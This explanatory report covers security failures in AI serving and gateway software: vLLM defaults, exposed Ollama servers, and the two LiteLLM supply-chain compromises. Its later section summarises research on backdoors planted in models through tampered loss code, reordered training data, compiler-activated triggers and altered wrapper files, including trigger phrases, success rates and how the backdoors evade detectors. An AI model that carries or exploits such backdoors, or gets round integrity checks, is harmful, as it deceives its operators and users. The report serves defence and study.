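Several vLLM advisories describe a flaw that the developers had already fixed elsewhere in the project, so a fix can miss similar code even within a single codebase. These repeated mistakes are more worrying than the large number of advisories, which may reflect that vLLM is popular and many people are examining it.

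### What vLLM leaves to operators

vLLM's security guide calls all traffic between machines "insecure by default" and tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network. Even a server on a single machine may need a firewall, because PyTorch can open a connection that other computers can reach. PyTorch's developers know about this and intend it to work that way.

The API key protects the main addresses where applications send requests, but not several others on the same server. Someone without the key may still be able to use the model through one of them, pause the server or update the model's weights. The weight update function exists for reinforcement learning, but on a public server it could let a stranger change how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

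The guide recommends placing a program called a reverse proxy between vLLM and its users to forward only the kinds of requests the operator has approved. It also recommends keeping development features off and restricting the websites from which vLLM may fetch images and video.

vLLM's maintainers divide responsibility much as Ray's did, and they state the dangers just as openly. But an operator who sets an API key has already tried to secure the server, and could reasonably assume that the key covers all of it. Extending the key to every sensitive function by default would protect people who never read the guide, although it would break programs that use those functions without a key.

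### How many model servers are open to the internet

Ollama is a program for running open models on one's own computer. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that Censys and the security research group SentinelLABS found 175,000 Ollama servers that anyone could reach, nearly a third of them in China. About 48% supported tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other services.

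Other counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about a thousand to more than 300,000. The newsletter article *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a Shodan search that had found 1,139 servers in September 2025, and found more than 25,000 in April 2026. Part of the increase came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. In May, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) passed on a warning from the security company Cyera about a flaw that could reveal the contents of a server's memory.

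The figure of 175,000 is probably the best guide, because the researchers also examined what the servers could do. Cyera's estimate is higher and more recent, but a server open to the internet may not be running a vulnerable version. None of these counts includes vLLM, whose servers are more likely to hold a company's own models and its customers' data.

A publicly accessible server can be dangerous even without a software flaw. A stranger can use the model for free, possibly to produce harmful content, and the owner may never look at the requests. If the model can call tools, the stranger may also be able to act through the owner's accounts.

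## LiteLLM: two malicious releases in 2026

In 2026, attackers twice put malicious code into official LiteLLM releases. Most of the dangers in PyTorch, Ray and vLLM, by contrast, came from code that the projects' own maintainers had written. In March, a hacking group stole a publishing token, which works like a password, and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's developers then built a new release pipeline. In October, an attacker took control of that pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish another malicious version.

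Both times, the malicious versions stayed on PyPI for less than three hours. Users who had pinned an older version, or who waited a day before upgrading, were safe. But both habits can delay security fixes, and LiteLLM released several important ones that year.

### Why attack a gateway?

LiteLLM is a gateway library that gives developers access to more than 100 models through one interface and holds the API keys for every provider they use. An attacker who breaks into it gets all of those keys, instead of the single key they may get from one chatbot. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, calls gateway libraries "uniquely high-value targets" for this reason.

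Stolen model keys are a safety problem as well as an expense. If someone uses a stolen key to produce harmful content, the requests appear to come from the paying customer, so the provider may investigate or block the customer instead of the attacker. An attacker who controls the gateway may also be able to read prompts, change the answers that applications receive, or turn off the gateway's content filters.

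LiteLLM is also widely installed, with more than 95 million downloads a month in early 2026. Some users have it only because they installed an agent framework or another tool that depends on it.

### March: a security scanner and a stolen token

The March attack began in another project, Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March, a hacking group called TeamPCP used one of the project's service accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026).

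LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their release pipeline to check their own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three weaknesses that together gave the attackers access:

- The developers had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version.
- Every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment, so Trivy could read credentials meant for other steps.
- Those credentials included long-lived tokens for PyPI and other publishing services, which an attacker could copy and use later.

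A scanner does not need a publishing token. If the developers had run Trivy separately, the malicious version would probably not have found one.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so anyone who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. On computers that installed either version, the malicious code collected credentials, including database passwords and keys to cloud accounts, and sent them to the attackers.

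A bug in the malicious code led to the attack's discovery. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that the bug crashed some of the machines the code ran on. The company FutureSearch was the first to report the release to PyPI. According to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), someone using the project owner's account then closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's accounts as well.

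LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told affected users to replace every key and password on their systems. People who ran the official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, were safe because the image used pinned dependencies. The developers stopped publishing new versions for six days, during which they compared the previous 20 versions on PyPI with the public source code and found them all clean.

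### How many installations took the newest version?

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and 12 more followed. PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, which stopped people from installing it.

PyPI used these figures to estimate how many installations simply take the newest version. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. The calculation is as follows:

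119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 malicious downloads a minute

783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%

Roughly 46% of installations during the attack were therefore of a malicious version, and the rest were presumably set to install an older one. PyPI estimates 40–50%. The share depends on the weekly number of installations, which is uncertain. It would be 39% with 20 million installations a week and 53% with 15 million.

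The estimate also compares a few hours on a Tuesday with an average that includes nights and weekends, so the true share could be higher or lower. One organisation can also account for many downloads, since an automated test system may reinstall LiteLLM every time a developer changes the code. Probably far fewer than 119,000 organisations were affected.

LiteLLM gave a much shorter time than PyPI. Its security update and the post by Dholakia and Jaff both say the malicious versions were on PyPI for "about 40 minutes". That is hard to reconcile with the 119,000 downloads, which would be almost 3,000 a minute, far above the usual rate for all versions of LiteLLM combined. The security company Sonatype also found that the versions were available for at least two hours (*Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*, 2026). PyPI runs the registry, so it is the best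 source for when it blocked a package. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice, telling users to check anything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

### The new pipeline

LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. It came from a new pipeline that Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, describes. The main changes were these:

- The developers test code in one repository and publish it from another, so that an attacker who gets into the first cannot easily reach the release credentials.
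- Security scans and tests run in isolated environments.
- The pipeline uses Trusted Publishing to upload packages to PyPI.
- The pipeline signs every Docker image.
- Nobody can change which image a release's version label on Docker Hub points to. (The developers planned the same rule for GitHub's image registry.)

Trusted Publishing removes the kind of token that the attackers stole in March, a stored PyPI token that works until somebody revokes it. Instead, the project tells PyPI which release pipeline is allowed to publish its package. When that pipeline runs, it proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token that expires soon afterwards, so a thief has very little time to use it.

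Trusted Publishing also makes it easier for a project to publish provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built. Users can then notice when a release did not come from the usual pipeline. This would have been useful in March, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI.

PyPI was also changing its defences. It gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted reporters, and enough of these reports can trigger a quarantine without waiting for staff. They did so for telnyx, another package that attackers compromised after the Trivy attack. But automatic quarantine still depends on somebody noticing the problem, and the malicious telnyx releases stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's.

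### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline publishes malware

The second attack started with a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository without noticing that it contained a master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that colleagues soon spotted the error, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys that needed revoking. They never revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it more than four months later.

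The master key gave access to an experimental system that let AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. The agents needed a GitHub token to do this, and the developers had given them one that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. A token for a separate account with limited permissions would have been enough. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system and took the owner's token. The attacker could then do anything the owner could in any of LiteLLM's repositories. GitHub normally asks for a second proof of identity before sensitive actions, but not when someone uses that type of token.

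Over the next 11 days, the attacker collected more credentials by adding code to LiteLLM's internal repositories and letting their automated pipelines run it. The stolen credentials included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The reforms after March were supposed to reduce the number of secrets that automated jobs could reach, but these repositories evidently still had some.

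The attacker then tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious copy. The copy's address differed from the real one by a single hyphen (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). The repository's strict approval rules, part of the March reforms, blocked the change at first. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and made the change.

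The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and by 13:23 people could no longer install it from PyPI. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because it was early morning in California and the staff had to wake the people with access to that registry.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
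| How the attackers published them | Uploaded them to PyPI with a stolen token | Used LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Public source code on GitHub | Clean | Clean |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000, counted by PyPI | About 49,000, counted by Wiz |

The October release was downloaded about 476 times a minute, compared with 783 for the March release. The rate may have fallen because more users had started to pin their versions, but the two counts come from different organisations, and a fair comparison would also require the total number of LiteLLM installations on the day of the October attack.

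*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the thieves were trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models each account could use. In a practice known as LLMjacking, criminals run AI models on other people's accounts and leave the victims with the bill. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in through the malicious release. This is weak evidence that few occurred, since victims have little reason to announce one. Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

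### The approval rule

LiteLLM normally requires an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account to approve it. That account works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office, so a remote attacker should not be able to use it. In the week of the attack, the developers relaxed the rule so that they could publish releases and bug fixes more often, allowing any engineer to approve a release that another had started. The attacker had tokens for two engineers, and used one to start the malicious release and the other to approve it.

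Jensen and Wang say the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway. They are probably right. The physical device protected the approving account but not the setting that required its approval, and the attacker had already used the owner's token to disable restrictions in the release repository.

Even so, the relaxed rule made the attack easier to hide. Removing a rule leaves an obvious entry in GitHub's logs, while a release that one engineer starts and another approves looks normal. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used separate tokens for this reason. Under the strict rule, the attacker would have had to make one more conspicuous change, which somebody might have noticed. But the earlier change to the release repository was also conspicuous, and the release still went out.

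The rule would have been much stronger if changing it had also required a second person's agreement. The same applies to a project that follows PyPI's advice to require a review before each release. An administrator who can turn off the review can publish without it, and so can anyone who steals that administrator's token.

### What a signature proves

After March, LiteLLM's developers wanted users to be able to "independently verify that a release came from us". The October release did come from them in the sense that their own pipeline built and signed it, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged in its later reports.

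A valid signature shows that a file was signed with a particular key and has not changed since, but it does not prove that the right person started the pipeline, that anyone reviewed the code, or that the package contains the code in the public repository. An attestation also names the pipeline, but the October release came from the correct pipeline.

On 15 November, LiteLLM began to sign its releases without a stored key that an attacker could steal. The new signature ties each release to the pipeline that produced it. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the check that users can run on a Docker image to verify that its signature belongs to the release workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. The October attacker changed the instructions in that repository and let the workflow run, so a release compromised in the same way would probably still pass this check.

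Comparing the package with the public source code would have been a better test. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) made this comparison for the security company SafeDep and found material that was not in any public version of LiteLLM's code. The comparison took some work because the GitHub tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to code with the version number 1.108.0, and the published package most closely matched a later version of the code than the tagged one. Five files in the package differed from that later version, and four of them had a harmless change that also appears in ordinary LiteLLM releases.

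If ordinary releases matched the public code exactly, any difference would be suspicious, and an automatic check could stop the installation. Exact matching is much easier for a gateway than for a trained model, because building ordinary software from the same code can give the same result every time. The check would have exposed the malicious versions in both March and October, but it would not help if an attacker put malicious code into the public repository itself.

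### Pinning

Pinning would have protected users from both attacks. Pinning Trivy to an exact older file would probably have protected LiteLLM too. A lockfile also protects people whose agent framework installs LiteLLM without their knowledge.

Pinning a package by version number doesn't always protect a project, because an attacker can sometimes attach that number to a different file. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of the tool that runs Trivy on GitHub. A project pinned to one of those 75 labels would have received malicious code. The October attack on LiteLLM affected Docker labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", which are supposed to move to new versions.

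PyPI therefore recommends lockfiles that include a hash for each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the installer rejects a file whose hash does not match. The popular command `pip freeze` records only the names and version numbers of installed packages, so its output does not give this protection.

PyPI now also prevents attackers from using stolen tokens or pipelines to poison old, stable releases, according to Seth Larson, who works on security for PyPI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Larson knew of no case of this happening, but thought that was only because attackers had not realised they could do it. The restriction mainly helps people who pin a version number without a hash.

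The main drawback of pinning is that users keep old flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM sensibly advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, because the newer versions were malicious. But LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed a serious flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in how the gateway checks API keys. It affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, which many users had just pinned. Someone who pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated would have avoided the malicious release in October, but would still have been running a gateway with a publicly known flaw.

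Liu and colleagues' survey of language model repositories found that this problem is common. Pinning works well for a team that regularly reviews its lockfile, but a small team may be safer with a method that needs less attention.

### Waiting before an upgrade

A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, is one such method. The installer skips any release less than, say, three days old. Users still get new versions automatically, but later. The installer uv already supported this in March 2026, and pip's developers planned to add a similar setting in April.

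Even a one-day wait would have protected users from all three malicious LiteLLM versions and the telnyx attack. Waiting is therefore very effective against malicious code that other people discover quickly.

A waiting period depends on other people finding the problem first. Trend Micro thinks the March attack might have continued unnoticed if the attackers had written better code, because crashes alerted people to it. If every user waited three days, nobody's machine would crash on the first day. But security companies also scan new packages without installing them on working systems. Sonatype reports that its tools detected and blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions within seconds of publication. If automated scanners can do this reliably, a waiting period would work even if almost everyone used one. Sonatype sells these tools, though, and success with one attack doesn't show how often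 they would miss a better-hidden one.

Waiting to install new releases can also protect users from ordinary mistakes. From 4 to 10 July, versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 of LiteLLM interfered with a feature that makes repeated requests cheaper, and some customers' teams spent two to three times as much per day until a fix came out. A three-day wait might not have been long enough to avoid this problem.

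The strongest argument against waiting is that some new releases fix dangerous flaws. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, argue that AI agents have made waiting riskier, because an attacker can use them to work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw before most users have upgraded. For this reason, LiteLLM now sends its most serious fixes to a private registry first. The longer users without access to that registry wait after a public fix, the longer they are exposed to a flaw that attackers may know about.

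Users can reduce this risk by making an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. However, the exception only works once an update is identified as a security fix. LiteLLM fixed CVE-2026-42208 in a stable release and published the advisory afterwards. Until the advisory came out, an update tool would have had no basis for skipping the waiting period.

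For most users, waiting a few days still seems worthwhile. A team that takes 11 days to install a fix, the median in the survey by Liu and colleagues, loses nothing if its installer waits three days, as long as someone can override the setting in an emergency. A company that runs a gateway on the public internet and normally installs fixes within hours has more to lose from a delay. It may be better off pinning its versions and checking each urgent release by hand.

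### Three other packages

Other AI libraries had similar incidents in 2026. In April, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library that simplifies training with PyTorch. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the maintainers found code in versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 that was malicious and seemed designed to collect credentials, and they told users to go back to 2.6.1. They removed the malicious versions and replaced the credentials used in their release process, but had not determined the cause when they last updated their notice on 12 May.

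PyTorch Lightning scored well above PyTorch in the survey of security discussions by Gao and colleagues. The attack shows that a project with more security discussion than most can still have a serious gap, though a single attack cannot show that those discussions were useless.

The attack on Mistral's package was part of a much larger campaign. On 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the official Python library for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral, but it was not affected, because its developers had written their own code for this instead of installing Mistral's package. They also have to maintain that code themselves.

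In November, attackers took over the official Python package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building AI agents. They published two versions that stole login details in roughly half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Microsoft has far more money for security than LiteLLM, so a lack of money is at most part of the explanation for such attacks.

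According to PyPI's staff, malicious code in a popular package can steal tokens from developers who publish packages of their own, and the attackers can then use those tokens to compromise those packages too. The March attack on LiteLLM followed this pattern, beginning with credentials stolen through Trivy. The published accounts of these incidents are mostly about stolen credentials, and none describes an attacker changing a model. As with the attacks on Ray, though, such a change would be hard to notice.

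## Experiments and accidents in which library code changed a model's behaviour

Library code can change how a model behaves, as well as expose credentials. In experiments, researchers have used training code to teach models hidden behaviour. They have also built models with backdoors that activate only when an ordinary compiler speeds the model up.

Accidents have also changed models' behaviour. At OpenAI, a reversed sign in the training code produced a model that wrote only sexually explicit text. At Anthropic, a compiler bug degraded one Claude model's answers for almost two weeks.

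### Tampering with the loss

The loss function measures how badly a model predicted its training data. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss, so anyone who controls the loss function largely controls what the model learns. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested what an attacker could do by changing only the code that computes the loss.

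"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" describes an attacker who knows the general task, such as recognising objects in photographs, but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. Someone who slips a change into an open-source library and waits for strangers to install it would be in roughly this position. In the paper's experiments, the tampered code trained each model to do both its normal task and a hidden one.

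| Normal task | Hidden behaviour | Normal accuracy without and with the backdoor | Success of the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | Label any picture with a certain pixel pattern "hen" | 65.3% and 65.3% | 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% and 96.0% | 95% |
| Count the faces in a photograph | Identify four particular people | 87.3% and 86.9% | 62% |
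| Judge whether a film review is positive | Call any review that mentions the director Ed Wood positive | 91.4% and 91.3% | 98% |

The film example is the most worrying, because anyone who mentions Ed Wood in a review triggers the backdoor, so the attacker does not need access to the model after training. The backdoored model called 98% of these reviews positive, but the normal model already did so for 53%. The models were also tiny by today's standards. The one that judged reviews, a version of RoBERTa, had 82 million parameters.

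The tampered code got past examples of the three main kinds of backdoor defence and lowered normal accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Those defences were mostly meant for people who had received data or a model from a stranger, so a team training on its own trusted data would have had little reason to use them. The attack also slowed training, but few users know exactly how long their training should take.

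Someone reading the source code could have found the change. The automated tests of three popular libraries, including Transformers, would probably have missed it, because they checked the shape of the loss (for instance, whether it was a single number) but not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed that developers publish a signed map of the calculations a model should perform, and that the training software compare every training step with it. The comparison would catch the extra calculations their attack needed.

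### Changing the order of the data

An attacker could also target the data loader. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) left every training example unchanged and changed only how the examples reached the model.

The order of training examples matters because each example changes the weights, and the effect of the next example depends on the new weights. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards a target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and then 0.25. If they are 0 and then 1, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Training software normally shuffles the data so that the effects of order roughly cancel out.

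The researchers assumed that the attacker could see and rearrange the data on its way to the model. In most tests, the attacker had no access to the model. By rearranging examples, they reduced an image classifier's best accuracy on new pictures from 90.5% to 31% or less. The classifier reached this reduced best only in the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still studying the data. In another test, they interfered with a single pass, and the damage was still visible 90 passes later.

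Most developers would notice a model that had barely learned anything, but a backdoor is harder to spot. The researchers created one using only genuine pictures with correct labels. Their trigger, a flag-like pattern that affected about 30% of the picture, produced the attacker's chosen answer 91% of the time at best when they had access to the model. This compared with 68% without access and over 99% when they altered the training data directly. A pattern of nine white lines, which affected just as much of the picture, worked only 34% of the time with access and 18% without. An unmodified model would give the attacker's chosen answer about 10% of the time by chance.

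The backdoor attack also controlled which pictures were used, so some could appear repeatedly and others not at all. Logging how often the software used each picture might reveal the attack. Shumailov and colleagues recommended that developers be able to prove where the randomness in their shuffling came from. If a developer recorded the random seed (the starting number from which software generates a shuffle), someone else could recompute the correct order and compare it with the one used.

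It is unclear how well this attack would work on a large language model. In a small test with news articles, reordering whole batches made almost no difference, but rearranging the articles within batches did serious damage. Language models also usually see most of their training text only once, whereas this attack used the first pass through the data to prepare for later ones.

### Compilers that activate a backdoor

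Operators often use a compiler to make a finished model run faster on a particular chip. The compiler combines calculations or changes their order, which should not affect the answer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a simple example:

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) ÷ √1.0 = 0.1 × x + 0.2

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so grouping the same sum differently can change the result, even though the groupings are mathematically equal. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large model performs billions of such operations, so the compiled version almost always gives slightly different numbers from the original.

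An earlier attack, *ImpNet* (2022), used a malicious compiler to insert a backdoor during compilation. The backdoor worked every time without reducing the model's accuracy. *ImpNet* describes detection from the compiled model as "intractable in general", although someone who knew exactly what to look for might find the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker who supplies a model can hide a backdoor in it that becomes active when the victim compiles the model with an official, unmodified compiler. They tested six models with three compilers, including PyTorch's, on two types of hardware. Before compilation, the backdoor's trigger did nothing and four backdoor detectors found no problem. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, and the models' answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same.

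The researchers also examined the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them, meaning input features that nobody had planted but that could change the model's answer after compilation. They searched for inputs on which a model was almost evenly split between two answers, so that a tiny rounding difference could change which one it gave. The result shows that compilation can change decisions in popular models, but not that the 31 models are dangerous in normal use.

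### The same attack on language models

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to seven open language models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that the attacker could change a model's weights before publishing it but had no control over the victim's software. The victim would test the model in PyTorch's ordinary mode, find nothing wrong, and then turn on a standard method for making it faster. The backdoor activated only when the faster mode was on and the prompt contained a certain phrase.

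The models chose between two answers in four kinds of task: judging the sentiment of a text, making medical decisions, controlling a robot and using software tools. With the trigger phrase, they gave the attacker's answer 85.1% of the time on average when PyTorch's compiler was on. The figure was 61.7% with CUDA Graphs, which reduces delays in starting work on NVIDIA's GPUs, and 95.4% with a method that stores numbers less precisely.

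The researchers then ran the models built for PyTorch's compiler on vLLM without adapting them. The average fell to 55.3%, and the backdoor worked at least half the time in 17 of 28 combinations of model and task. An attacker would therefore have some chance of success without knowing which inference server the victim used.

These averages make the attack look somewhat stronger than it was, because an unmodified model could also choose the attacker's answer. In the 14 combinations for which Wang and colleagues report detailed results, unmodified models did so about 37% of the time on average, and one unmodified model did so in every medical test. A change in a model's answers between the two modes is better evidence of a working backdoor. On the sentiment task, a modified Mistral model gave the correct answer 99% of the time in ordinary mode and the attacker's answer 100% of the time in compiled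 mode. The corresponding figures for a modified Qwen model on the medical task were only 55% and 70%.

Testing the model on the software that will serve it would not be enough to find this backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the phrase. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the attack's average success from 85% to 47%. Using more precise numbers reduced it only to 77%, but often made the backdoor appear in ordinary mode too. The best defence was brief training on a small set of trusted examples, after which the backdoor worked at most 2% of the time on any model. The researchers did not test an attacker who had prepared for this defence.

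The chip a model runs on can also trigger a backdoor. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) reports success rates above 90% in making models answer a chosen input differently on selected hardware.

### Code that edits the answer

Applications usually surround a model with wrapper code that assembles the prompt and formats the reply. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) considered an attacker who republishes a genuine model with an altered wrapper and settings file. Neither file looked suspicious alone, but together they changed the model's reply before the user saw it.

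The experiment covered 15 models and made only harmless changes, such as adding a banner. On five recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, the change worked in 91–100% of tests. Scanners and filters reduced this to 68–80%. When the weights were signed but the wrapper was not, the success rate was 75–82%. Signing the complete bundle would block the attack, unless the attacker also controlled the pipeline that signed it, as in LiteLLM's October release.

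The useful finding is that a user can verify every weight and still receive altered answers. It is not surprising that a program can edit text after a model has written it, and testing more models adds little because the attack barely depends on the model.

### The reversed sign at OpenAI

In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model with ratings from people. Training rewarded text that people would rate highly and subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from natural language:

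reward = rating − penalty

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced nonsense, because the model would also have earned more for drifting away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty. For the penalty, the two reversals cancelled out:

faulty reward = −rating − penalty

The model therefore stayed fluent while learning to write the kind of text that people rated lowest. OpenAI had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that, regardless of the prompt.

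The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. The raters saw the model's outputs during training but had no way to stop the run. The researchers later suggested giving raters something like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt the production line.

The bug was in OpenAI's own code, so it affected one experiment. A similar bug in a shared training library could affect every team that upgraded to the faulty version. Most teams would probably notice such an extreme result before releasing a model, but they might miss a bug that reversed only a small part of the reward, such as a penalty for one kind of harmful advice.

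### Three bugs behind Claude's worse answers

In August and early September 2025, people complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation, which blamed three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
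- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It lasted four days for the Opus models and just over a week for Sonnet 4.
- A hidden bug in XLA, Google's compiler, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It interfered with the step that finds the most probable next tokens.

Only the compiler bug was clearly a library fault. None of the three problems was in the weights, so someone who examined only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

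Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and the bugs caused different symptoms on different chips. The company described the resulting complaints as a "confusing mix" that did not point to one cause. It promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places. The programmer Mike Hearn criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. Hearn noted that the published test for the compiler bug only printed results for a person to inspect.

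### When training and inference software disagree

While training Mellum 2, JetBrains found that its training library and vLLM gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues found much larger differences between vLLM and FSDP, PyTorch's tool for splitting training across GPUs. With identical weights, vLLM sometimes gave a token a probability of 1 when FSDP gave it 0.

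*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B. The average difference was small, but for a few tokens it reached the maximum possible. The most probable next token also sometimes changed. One changed token can greatly alter the rest of the answer, because the model continues from it.

Most of the causes are mundane. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that one program may round an intermediate result that another keeps at higher precision. vLLM also combines some calculations that Transformers may do separately. Operators often set the software to ignore unlikely tokens, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reported probability may then differ from the one used to choose the token.

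In reinforcement learning, this means that the model makes its attempts with one set of probabilities and learns from them with another. Yao and colleagues corrected for this by giving each token a weight:

weight = the smaller of (probability in the trainer ÷ probability in vLLM) and a fixed limit

If vLLM gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.4, the token gets 80% of its normal weight. The limit stops a few extreme tokens from dominating training.

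Developers can also remove the disagreement between the training and inference programs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes changes to vLLM and FSDP that made their probabilities for Qwen3-8B bit-for-bit identical. Training on mathematics problems then went faster and earned higher rewards. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* similarly reports that a smaller Qwen model earned less reward over 100 steps when the two programs calculated differently.

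These results concern rewards, and it is unclear how often a mismatch changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. Wang and colleagues show that someone can deliberately make a model's decisions depend on such differences, but not how often this happens by accident.

### Why ordinary tests miss these errors

The best evidence on how common silent errors are comes from PyTorch's compiler. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them (19%), the compiler made a model give wrong output without a crash or warning. Another 58 concerned crashes in the compiler.

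The researchers then studied 116 silent bugs that PyTorch's developers had confirmed and fixed. Together, five leading compiler-testing tools found only about a third of the bugs the researchers tried them on. One silent bug ruined a training run of Ai2's language model OLMo by keeping it from learning properly. vLLM also uses PyTorch's compiler, so such bugs can affect finished models too.

Many of the bugs appeared only in unusual conditions, such as extreme values or rarely used settings, so a test with typical inputs would have missed them. The researchers designed a tool to recreate these conditions and found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

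Rounding makes testing even harder, because a test of a model usually has to allow small differences in the output, whereas a test of ordinary software can require an exact answer. If the limit is too strict, tests constantly fail because of harmless rounding, but a looser limit can let real errors pass. Chen and colleagues ran 100 random inputs through three normal models before and after compilation and found differences of less than about one in a million, with no change in the models' decisions. Most developers would reasonably accept such a compiler, yet the researchers' attack relied on differences of this kind.

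Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so a user who gets a strange answer may assume it was chance. An operator often needs many answers to tell whether the model is slightly worse or the bad answers came up by chance.

### What better checks can find

| Check | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a training run exactly | A faulty machine, or tampering with one of the runs | Tampered code that both runs use |
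| Comparing the numbers from two programs | Compiler bugs and mismatches between training and inference | Differences below the permitted limit |
| Evaluating the model's behaviour | Large changes, such as those from a reversed sign | Rare errors, and backdoors whose trigger is not in the test |

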